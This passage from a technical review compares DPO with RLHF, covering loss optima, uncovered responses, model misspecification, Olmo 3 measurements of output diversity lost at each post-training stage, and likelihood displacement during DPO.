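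RLHF starts from the same labels, and the Bradley-Terry loss for its reward model has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less vulnerable in practice because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty in the next stage can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. The two methods can therefore have different optima on the same data with the same β, because they end up using different rewards.

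To restore the agreement, Fisch and colleagues train an explicit reward model and then fit the policy with a squared-error loss, so that its margin on each pair matches the difference between the two reward scores. If the rewards are finite and the pairs cover all responses, the policy that minimizes this loss is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for any β above zero. Fitting the policy requires no human labels, so a developer can use as many pairs as the reward model can score.

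An infinite margin can remove more or less diversity, depending on which responses the raters compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three actions on a complete ranking, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$. Each action had its own free parameter, and training ran for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on $a$ at every strength of the KL penalty they tried, because minimizing its loss leads to total collapse when one response beats every alternative.

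The result is different when only one pair among many responses is compared. If the reference model gives 1,000 responses with equal probability and one pair is labeled, a policy can reach the lowest possible loss by removing the rejected response and leaving the other 999 equally likely. Its entropy is then only 0.001 nats below the reference model's 6.91. So infinite margins remove rejected responses but don't cause collapse on their own. The effect on diversity depends on how the policy distributes probability over the remaining responses.

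IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared loss, which is minimized at a finite margin even when the same response always wins. In a problem with two equally likely responses and a unanimous preference, IPO's optimum gives the winner probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. That is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's minimum is at 100% for both values. β therefore controls the optimum again, but IPO's optimum still differs from the RLHF target because IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the response's average win rate.

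### When the pairs leave most responses out

The DPO loss includes only responses that appear in a preference pair. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms, using one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset has two entries, one in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and one in which $y_2$ beats $y_1$, so $y_3$ does not appear in the loss.

Suppose the reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of 1/3. The two labels cancel, so the loss is lowest when the margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is zero, which happens whenever the policy gives them equal probability. This is true of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and also of (0, 0, 1) if the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ stay equal as they approach zero. Both policies have an average loss of $\log 2$, as does every policy in between, including the uniform distribution. The entropy is 1.10 nats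 for the uniform distribution, 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 0 for (0, 0, 1), so the loss in this example gives no information about diversity.

The RLHF objective would distinguish between these policies because its KL penalty covers every response the policy can produce, including responses that were never compared. Relative to the uniform reference, the penalty is zero for the uniform policy, 0.41β for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.10β for (0, 0, 1). If all three rewards are equal, the uniform policy therefore scores highest. DPO uses the reference model only for the probabilities of responses in the dataset, so moving probability to $y_3$ incurs no penalty.

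Each training pair affects the DPO loss only through its margin, which is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of probability under the trained model to probability under the reference model. There are vastly more possible responses than training pairs, so many changes to these log-ratios leave every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The set of such changes is called the null space of the comparison matrix. For any prompt, the policy can lower the log-probability of every response in the dataset by the same amount and give the freed probability to responses outside the dataset without changing the loss.

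The RLHF optimum is still among the solutions whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite, but so are many other policies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this for the IPO loss with three actions, of which raters compare only two. The same is true of DPO because any policy that is optimal for some best-fitting reward also minimizes the DPO loss, and rewards that fit equally well can differ in any way on responses that nobody compared. A reward model selects one solution by assigning those responses a score, whether or not the score is right. In DPO, the solution that training reaches depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and how the network generalizes.

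The solution becomes unique again if the comparisons cover every response that the reference model can produce. Sampling the pairs from the reference model would achieve this with unlimited data, but two responses per prompt leave almost all of those responses uncovered.

The problems caused by fixed winners and missing responses make each other worse. Fisch and colleagues consider pairs that share no responses, with one label for each pair and a free parameter for every response. They prove that a policy minimizes the DPO loss exactly when it drives the probability of every rejected response to zero and keeps the probability of every chosen response above zero. Nearly all the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. In the example with 1,000 responses, a policy that puts 99.9% on one response that no rater saw can have the same limiting loss as the policy that keeps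 999 responses equally likely. The first policy has an entropy of about 0.01 nats, and the second has an entropy of 6.91 nats.

An optimizer might still avoid the strange solutions in practice, since it starts at the reference model rather than picking a minimizer at random. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a toy version of text generation, in which a small recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each step. They first trained the network to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single pair of sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to some sequences outside the pair, while the probability of both sequences in the pair fell. Gradient training can therefore reach this part of the solution set, but a toy network trained on one pair is weak evidence of how far a large model goes in that direction.

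### When the model cannot represent the target

So far, we have assumed that a model can give each response any probability. But a language model computes all its probabilities from one set of weights, so changing one response's probability also changes others. Fisch and colleagues stress that models have far more parameters than there are training pairs, which lets them fit every label. But there are far more possible texts than parameters, so a model that fits every label may still be unable to match the target distribution everywhere.

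Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that this limit can make DPO harmful even with unlimited Bradley-Terry votes and a perfect optimizer. DPO selects the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the votes, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. If no policy's implicit rewards match the true rewards exactly, the policy DPO selects depends on those weights.

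Their example has three responses, which can be called fair, good and poor, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1.$$

At θ = 0, all three responses are equally likely, and the average reward is 1. This policy cannot make the fair response more likely relative to the poor one without making the good response less likely. If nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between fair and poor, DPO must set βθ close to 1 to match the votes. At β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the probabilities become 37% fair, 30% good and 33% poor. The average reward falls to 0.97, below the untrained model's.

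RLHF with the same one-parameter policy and an accurate reward model would move θ the other way, to about −0.05, and raise the average reward to about 1.02. DPO would also do well if the data had equal numbers of all three comparisons, with θ at about −0.04. The votes are always accurate and cover all the responses, so DPO's failure comes entirely from the combination of limited capacity and an uneven choice of pairs.

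The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues uses an approximation that is accurate for large β, where the policy stays near the reference model. This example doesn't need the approximation, because the implicit rewards change in exact proportion to θ. At β = 0.1, DPO trained on a dataset dominated by fair-poor comparisons would give the fair response 99.995% of the probability, while RLHF would give nearly all of it to the good response. Both policies are almost completely collapsed, so measuring their entropy would not reveal that DPO had missed the RLHF optimum.

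To correct the problem, they added an adjustable number for each response in the training data, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after the corrected method. The gain suggests the limitation matters for real models, although accuracy is an indirect test of it and does not measure diversity.

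Whether limited capacity favors RLHF or DPO depends on which model is limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods under unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge them by the true KL-regularized objective. When the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the target, both methods reach the target. If only the policy is too weak, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use a separate reward model. This case is realistic, since an early RLHF system paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

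Shi and colleagues also prove that when the policy is too weak, drawing fresh pairs from the current model does not always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to close it. A difference between DPO and RLHF on the same task may therefore not come from on-policy sampling.

With limited data, the methods can differ even if both models are strong enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $k\log d/n$, up to smaller factors. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because its parameterization hides the sparse structure. When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, DPO needs many more comparisons to get as close to the true reward.

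### Must the target itself prefer the chosen response?

A recent paper proposes one further condition. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state that the methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on every pair. In terms of the reference model, the condition is

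$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, the KL penalty can outweigh the reward, so that the optimum favors the rejected response too. Whether DPO differs from RLHF in this case is an open question.

It does not when the data contain true Bradley-Terry frequencies. With an 80:20 vote, β = 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of −20, the reward difference is $\log 4$, so the optimum has a log-ratio of $-20+13.9$, or −6.1. At that log-ratio, the less popular response is still more than 400 times as likely as the popular one, which violates the condition. The DPO loss also reaches its minimum at −6.1, where the margin is 1.39 and the average loss is 0.500. Raising the log-ratio to zero, so that the policy no longer favors the less popular response, increases the loss to 0.527. The formula for the minimum does not restrict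 the sign of $\delta_\pi$.

Yang and colleagues reach a different answer in their theorem because they treat the data differently in the two halves of the proof. They use Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that the condition is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they start at the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and observe that the loss falls. That calculation includes only the labels that favor the chosen response. Under an 80:20 vote, a fifth of the labels favor the other response, and the loss on those labels rises. At the optimum the two changes cancel to first order, leaving a small net increase.

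The same step would also work for pairs that satisfy the condition, because giving a fixed winner more probability always lowers the loss. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the sign of the log-ratio. DPO's minimum differs from the finite RLHF optimum on every pair when winners are fixed, but matches it when the data reflects the true preference frequencies. In a clarification before their proofs, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign, and place DPO's optimum at an infinite log-ratio. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already described this problem with fixed winners.

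In their measurements, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum failed to prefer the chosen response on 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, while the reward shifted them by only 0.20 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. If those rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the ideal optimum for this dataset is close to the reference model, and a severe collapse after DPO would need another cause. But many reward models use an arbitrary scale, so the small shift may be partly due to the units.

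Yang and colleagues also trained models from reference models they had deliberately damaged by teaching them to imitate rejected answers. Requiring an extra margin in the DPO loss raised the length-corrected win rate in an automated comparison from 15–17% to 24–28%. This is good evidence that the extra margin helps compensate for a poor reference model. It doesn't test the equivalence theorem, because the extra margin is designed to change the optimum.

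### Three meanings of "the target"

"The target of DPO" can mean the ideal optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the policies that minimize the DPO loss on the actual dataset, or the policy at which training stops. The table compares them for one pair of responses where the true vote is 80:20, the dataset has a single label favoring the popular response, the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and β = 0.1.

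| | Margin | Odds of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal optimum | 1.39 | About 1 million to 1 |
| Minimum of the actual loss | Infinite | The rejected response has probability zero |
| Training stopped at a loss of 0.1 | 2.25 | About 6 billion to 1 |

The rewards, the reference model and β fully determine only the ideal optimum, and the calculations of how narrow the target is apply only to that optimum. Many policies minimize the actual loss, and they can include both broad and collapsed ones. People use the stopping policy, and experimenters measure its diversity. That policy depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the data as well as on the loss.

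Stopping early can bring the model closer to the ideal optimum, since the margin on a fixed-winner pair starts at zero and passes through the ideal value as it grows. But no single stopping time suits all pairs. The ideal margin is 0.20 for a 55:45 vote and 1.39 for an 80:20 vote, yet with one label each, two such pairs can give the optimizer the same training signal. Generalization helps somewhat because a language model shares its weights across prompts, so labels on similar pairs can act like repeated votes on one pair.

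Applying the target explanation to DPO means claiming that the policy is close to the ideal optimum when training stops. A low training loss does not support that claim and can be evidence against it. If the true preference on every pair were split 80:20 and each pair had one label, the average training loss at the ideal optimum would be about 0.50. A model with a loss far below that would have fitted the individual labels instead of the underlying preferences.

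## How much diversity is lost at the DPO stage?

Researchers can measure how much diversity DPO removes, without knowing DPO's target, by comparing a model's answers just before and just after the DPO stage. The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that include summarization, math, programming, fiction and questions about contested values.

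### Three routes from one base model

All 13 checkpoints descend from the same base model. The developers took it along three routes.

The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, continues with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and ends with on-policy reinforcement learning. The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Its DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs. The RL-Zero route skips fine-tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

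The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and turned each answer into a sentence embedding $e_i$. With $K=16$, their main measure of semantic diversity is the average distance between two answers:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Diversity is zero when all the answers have the same embedding. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

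| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

Measuring diversity loss against the base model understates how much DPO removed from the model it started with. Instruct had 62% of the base model's diversity before DPO and 39% after, so it lost 37% of its remaining diversity. Think had 38% before DPO and lost about a tenth of that.

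The Instruct model lost more than a third of its remaining semantic diversity even though it trained on fixed pairs, which contradicts the strictest form of the on-policy explanation.

### Why did Instruct lose more than Think?

The average loss of 23 points combines two different groups of tasks. The Instruct model lost between 42 and 63 points at the DPO stage on six tasks: two news summarization tasks, two sets of math problems, a test of predicting what short programs do, and a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the other nine, the change ranged from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 21.

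DPO removed the most diversity on tasks where fine-tuning had left the most. On CRUXEval, a program-prediction task, fine-tuning removed 9 points and DPO removed 63. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fine-tuning removed 73 and DPO only 4. Across the 15 tasks, the correlation between the two losses is about −0.75. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model cannot lose diversity it no longer has, and an error in measuring the fine-tuned model pushes the two losses in opposite directions. Still, the pattern appears within a single DPO run, so it cannot come from differences between the Think and Instruct preference data.

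The small loss in the Think route is weak evidence that DPO is harmless, because the fine-tuned Think model's answers already varied little before DPO. The average distance between them fell only from 0.120 to 0.104. The paper suggests that a model with so little diversity places both responses of a pair near its most likely output, which makes the gradients small. That would make sense if the pairs resembled the model's own answers, but nothing guarantees this in an offline dataset.

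Another possibility is that DPO in the Instruct route removed variety that fine-tuning had only recently added and that was easy to undo. Instruct began as the fine-tuned Think model, whose diversity had already collapsed. A second round of fine-tuning partly restored it, raising the average distance from 0.120 to 0.190, and DPO brought it back to 0.119. Testing this possibility would require running the same DPO stage on a model fine-tuned directly from the base model.

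Think and Instruct also differ in format. The researchers removed Think's reasoning before measuring diversity, so variety in how it reached an answer did not count. They also made the Think models answer without reasoning, and concluded that diversity did not recover. Their scores support this on most tasks, but on all three summarization tasks, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose by 80% or more without reasoning, and its summaries became much worse. Format may therefore explain some of the difference between the two routes.

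DPO can increase a model's diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it raised the Instruct model's semantic diversity from 0.105 to 0.141, and the reinforcement learning stage then cut it to 0.078.

### What RL-Zero adds

The RL-Zero models learned entirely from their own samples and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This is only weak evidence against the on-policy explanation, because many of them had barely changed and so had little opportunity to collapse. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%. The final Instruct model solved about 80%, and the final Think model solved 93%.

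After longer on-policy training on programming, one RL-Zero model solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its answers overall were slightly more diverse than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its correct programs were less diverse than those of the Instruct model after DPO (0.071 against 0.095).

RL-Zero also differs from preference training in its rewards. It mostly rewards answers that pass an automatic check, and two correct answers usually earn the same reward, so it lacks the slight differences in reward that a small β would magnify.

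RL-Zero also has no KL penalty, so the usual target $\pi^*$ does not exist, and RL-Zero cannot be used to test whether models collapse because they reach it. Under the on-policy explanation, the penalty restrains collapse, so it is somewhat surprising that so much diversity survives without it. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because most of the models have learned so little.

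### Wording and meaning can move in opposite directions

The researchers used three other measures besides the average distance between embeddings. One is lexical, and counts the distinct words and phrases of up to five words in the 16 answers, then divides by the number expected for that much text. Another uses a classifier to detect whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 when the answers imply each other, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outnumber implications.

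The fourth measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different answers the sample contains. It takes the matrix of cosine similarities between the embeddings, divides it by 16, and calculates the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues:

$$V=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

A set of sixteen identical answers scores 1, and a set with eight copies each of two unrelated answers scores 2.

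The Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the average distance, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. It can still distinguish cases that have the same average distance. An average distance of 0.125 could mean that 15 answers are identical and one is unrelated, or that all 16 differ slightly from each other. The Vendi score would be about 1.3 in the first case and 2.0 in the second. For the Instruct model after DPO, the average distance is 0.119 and the average Vendi score is about 1.8. This suggests small differences among many answers more than a single unusual answer, although averages over many prompts can't confirm this.

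At the Instruct model's DPO stage, semantic diversity fell on 14 of the 15 tasks while lexical diversity rose on 12. Logical diversity, which the researchers did not measure on programming tasks, rose on six, fell on five and stayed the same on one. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles show the contrast clearly:

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.43 | 0.53 |
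| Semantic distance | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| Logical diversity | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Vendi score | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Measured only by distinct phrases, these summaries became more diverse after DPO, but that measure also responds to repetition within each answer. On story writing, it rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.72 after fine-tuning and 0.80 after DPO, while semantic distance fell from 0.540 to 0.276 and then 0.225. The base model's low phrase score may come partly from stories that repeat themselves, which has little to do with how much the stories differ from one another.

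The earlier paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its complete outputs, and reports that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. Next-token entropy is therefore a poor substitute for comparing complete outputs.

### Did DPO remove mistakes or alternatives?

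A model's answers can become less diverse because it makes fewer kinds of mistakes, which few people would object to. To distinguish this from a loss of valid alternatives, the Olmo 3 researchers measured diversity on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If diversity also falls from the base model to the trained models among correct answers, the model has lost valid alternatives. If the drop disappears when only correct answers are counted, training has mostly removed errors.

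The split depends heavily on the task. The researchers report that 83% of the fall in diversity persisted among correct answers on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The share was 57–64% on the math tasks, 38% on MBPP (a set of basic programming problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure is doubtful because the researchers' diversity scores for the final Instruct model imply a share of about 62%.

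Comparisons with the base model have a further problem. The correct-only measure uses only prompts on which a model gave at least two correct answers. When accuracy rises sharply, the set of prompts changes too, and a weak base model contributes mainly easy ones. Accuracy changed much less during DPO, so comparing the Instruct model before and after that stage gives a cleaner result:

| Task | Accuracy | Diversity of all answers | Diversity of correct answers |
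|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73% → 77% | 0.105 → 0.141 | 0.098 → 0.137 |
| MATH-Algebra | 56% → 51% | 0.132 → 0.071 | 0.110 → 0.067 |
| MATH-Geometry | 26% → 23% | 0.179 → 0.096 | 0.140 → 0.082 |
| IFEval | 79% → 79% | 0.172 → 0.154 | 0.171 → 0.155 |
| HumanEval | 63% → 73% | 0.112 → 0.095 | 0.109 → 0.095 |
| MBPP | 32% → 33% | 0.111 → 0.073 | 0.098 → 0.059 |

The results on the two MATH tasks are the strongest evidence that DPO removed valid alternatives. Diversity among correct answers fell by about 40% on each task, and accuracy also fell, so better quality cannot explain the loss. About 70% of the fall in overall diversity remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. DPO also made the model less useful to someone who samples several answers to each problem. On MATH-Geometry, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 61% to 55%, though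 the lower accuracy per attempt must account for some of that.

On the programming tasks, the result depends on the measure. Correct programs also became more alike when compared using a second embedding model, designed for code. But the diversity of their syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together, rose at the DPO stage, from 0.59 to 0.67 on HumanEval and from 0.68 to 0.78 on MBPP. DPO may have made the programs more alike in content while allowing more ways of arranging them.

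A text has no single correct summary, so the researchers asked another language model to compare the summaries with reference summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the Instruct model won only 20% of comparisons before DPO and 95% afterwards, so much of the diversity it lost may have been bad summaries. That explanation for the lost diversity is less convincing on Reddit posts, where the model's win rate hardly changed, from 72% to 70%, while semantic distance fell by a quarter.

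### The drop in story generation

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Olmo models, found the steepest diversity loss at the DPO stage. It examined story writing with two older generations, OLMo and OLMo 2, both with about 7 billion parameters. The study used 53 Reddit writing prompts with at least 50 human stories each. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1. Each story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models given only the prompt often produced something other than a story.

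Diversity measured prompt by prompt declined at each successive stage. The sharpest drops at DPO were in recall and MAUVE, which compare the whole collection of generated stories with the human collection. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space covered by the model's stories, and MAUVE measures how closely the two distributions match. A later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards had little effect.

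These results are evidence that offline DPO can reduce diversity, but MAUVE and recall also respond to other changes. MAUVE falls when quality falls. Recall falls when a model moves away from the style of Reddit stories, even if its new stories differ greatly from each other. Each sample also continued a different human opening, so the experiment measured how varied the continuations were, not how many different stories a model would invent from one prompt.

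The choice of measure may explain why Olmo 3 shows a different pattern on story prompts from the same dataset. In the Instruct route, fine-tuning removed 49 points of semantic diversity and DPO removed 9. The two studies also used different models, training data and sampling temperatures, so their results do not contradict each other, but they do not support a general claim that most diversity is lost at the DPO stage.

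Peeperkorn and colleagues also found that the same trained model wrote even less diverse stories when the request was in a chat template. But the fully trained models wrote less diverse stories than the base models even when both received plain text prompts, so the template caused only part of the loss.

### DPO and PPO from the same starting model

Concern about diversity began with on-policy training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO on summarization and instruction following in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They used LLaMA 7B and set β to 0.05 for the summarization models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1 and measured lexical, semantic and logical diversity. PPO substantially reduced the diversity of answers to the same prompt and, on some measures, also made answers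 to different prompts more alike.

They measured the loss against the fine-tuned model that PPO started from, which is an advantage over comparing finished products. They also included best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from the fine-tuned model and returns the one with the highest reward. This helps separate the effect of using a reward model from the effect of optimizing against it with PPO. But they did not include DPO, so their comparison cannot show whether the target, the sampling loop or another part of training caused any loss under PPO.

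Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained one fine-tuned LLaMA-7B checkpoint separately with DPO and PPO, using the same combined helpfulness and safety data. They averaged a lexical, a semantic and a logical measure into one diversity score. At temperature 1, on prompts similar to the training data, the score was 0.469 before preference training, 0.474 after DPO and 0.480 after PPO. Across four test sets, DPO and PPO never differed by more than 0.022. PPO was slightly more diverse on all four, but at temperature 0.1 DPO was more diverse on three.

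If on-policy sampling caused most of the collapse, PPO's outputs should have been clearly less diverse than DPO's, but the scores don't show this. They also show almost no collapse under either method, which limits what we can learn from the comparison. Averaging the measures may be partly responsible, because more varied wording can offset less varied meaning. Janiak and colleagues report that semantic diversity, measured alone, fell relative to the fine-tuned model under every method except ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one loss function.

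The DPO and PPO models may also have moved different distances from their common starting point. Janiak and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.4 for PPO, after tuning PPO to keep its KL divergence below 6. The DPO model wrote longer answers too, which complicates any comparison based on phrases or embeddings.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, who also carried out the Olmo 3 study, made a broader comparison in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B with five preference methods, including DPO, PPO and GRPO, and tested whether skills learned in one domain, such as summarizing Reddit posts, carried over to another, such as summarizing news. For summarization, they measured diversity with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1.

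They link mode collapse to training data in which a larger model's answers for the new domain were preferred over the original human-written ones. Training on this data improved performance in that domain but made the output less varied. Such data can reduce a model's diversity before any difference between DPO and PPO matters, because fine-tuning and preference training both push the model toward a single larger model's answers.

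Their results also show why a shared starting point is not enough for a fair comparison. The models all started from Olmo 3 7B with the same mixed fine-tuning, followed by preference training on Reddit summaries. Against reference summaries from Reddit, the DPO model won 88% of comparisons, the GRPO model 72%, and the PPO model 46%. Any difference in diversity between these models could come from how much each had improved, and an undertrained PPO model could look diverse for the same reason that most RL-Zero models do.

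A matched experiment would start DPO and PPO from the same fine-tuned model and fit PPO's reward model to the pairs that DPO uses. It would save checkpoints throughout both runs and compare diversity first at equal KL divergence from the starting model, then at equal reward. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would help separate the effect of the method from chance. Sampling at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens would measure each model's own distribution, whereas the temperature of 0.6 in the Olmo 3 study sharpens every distribution before it is measured. Even on the base model, lowering the temperature from its recommended setting of 1 reduced semantic diversity by 11% on average, although the limit on unlikely tokens was loosened at the same time.

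## Where does the probability go when chosen and rejected responses both become less likely?

DPO trains a model to prefer one response to another, but the probability of the chosen response often falls during training, and that of the rejected response falls further. Probabilities must sum to one, so other responses gain whatever the pair loses. If most of the gain goes to responses that were already common, the model's answers become less varied, even though the dataset never changed and the model never trained on its own output. This loss of variety would support the optimizer explanation.

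### Why the loss allows both to fall

For a given reference model, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. Suppose the reference model gives each response 10%. Lowering the chosen response to 5% and the rejected one to 1% makes the chosen response five times as likely as the rejected one. So does raising the chosen response to 50% and leaving the rejected one at 10%. At β = 0.1, both changes cut the loss from 0.693 to 0.616.

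Which change happens depends on how the two responses share the model's weights. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, work out the effect of a single small step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The step moves the weights in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

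The gap between the two log-probabilities grows in proportion to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step does not increase the loss. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. In that case, pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one, by more than the direct push up. This requires the rejected response to have the larger gradient, which can happen when it is longer, because a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens.

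### Similar responses

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier research attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model responded with a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. After a short round of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training,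 averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Mainly Yes, also No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of No, but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

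The chosen token also lost probability when they skipped the fine-tuning, and when they replaced DPO with IPO.

A model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" can end up answering "Yes". The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and compares it with an output vector for each token. The better the match, the higher the token's score, or logit. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way, which can include "Yes".

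Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number: 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. No minus Never is +1, so a full step raises the logit of Yes by 1 and lowers the logits of No by 1 and Never by 2. No is now further ahead of Never, but Yes has gained on both. If the model started at 85% No, 10% Never and 5% Yes, it ends at 68%, 3% and 29%. The entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.73 nats, so this model gives more varied but worse answers. The example ignores the simultaneous change to the output vectors, which favors No.

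For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to become less likely, but uses hidden embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and became more likely at the low end of the ranking. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses, so the losses depend on how similar the responses are inside the model.

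The largest practical effect appeared in training models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt before training, and a judge model preferred refusals to compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

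The rejected responses in this experiment came from the model itself, so displacement can occur without responses that the model would rarely write. Razin and colleagues did not measure how displacement affected diversity, but a model that stops refusing may well give more varied answers, because refusals tend to resemble each other.

### The squeezing effect

Displacement reduces diversity if the lost probability goes to the model's favorite outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a reason why it often does, and named it the squeezing effect. The cause lies in the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities:

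$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

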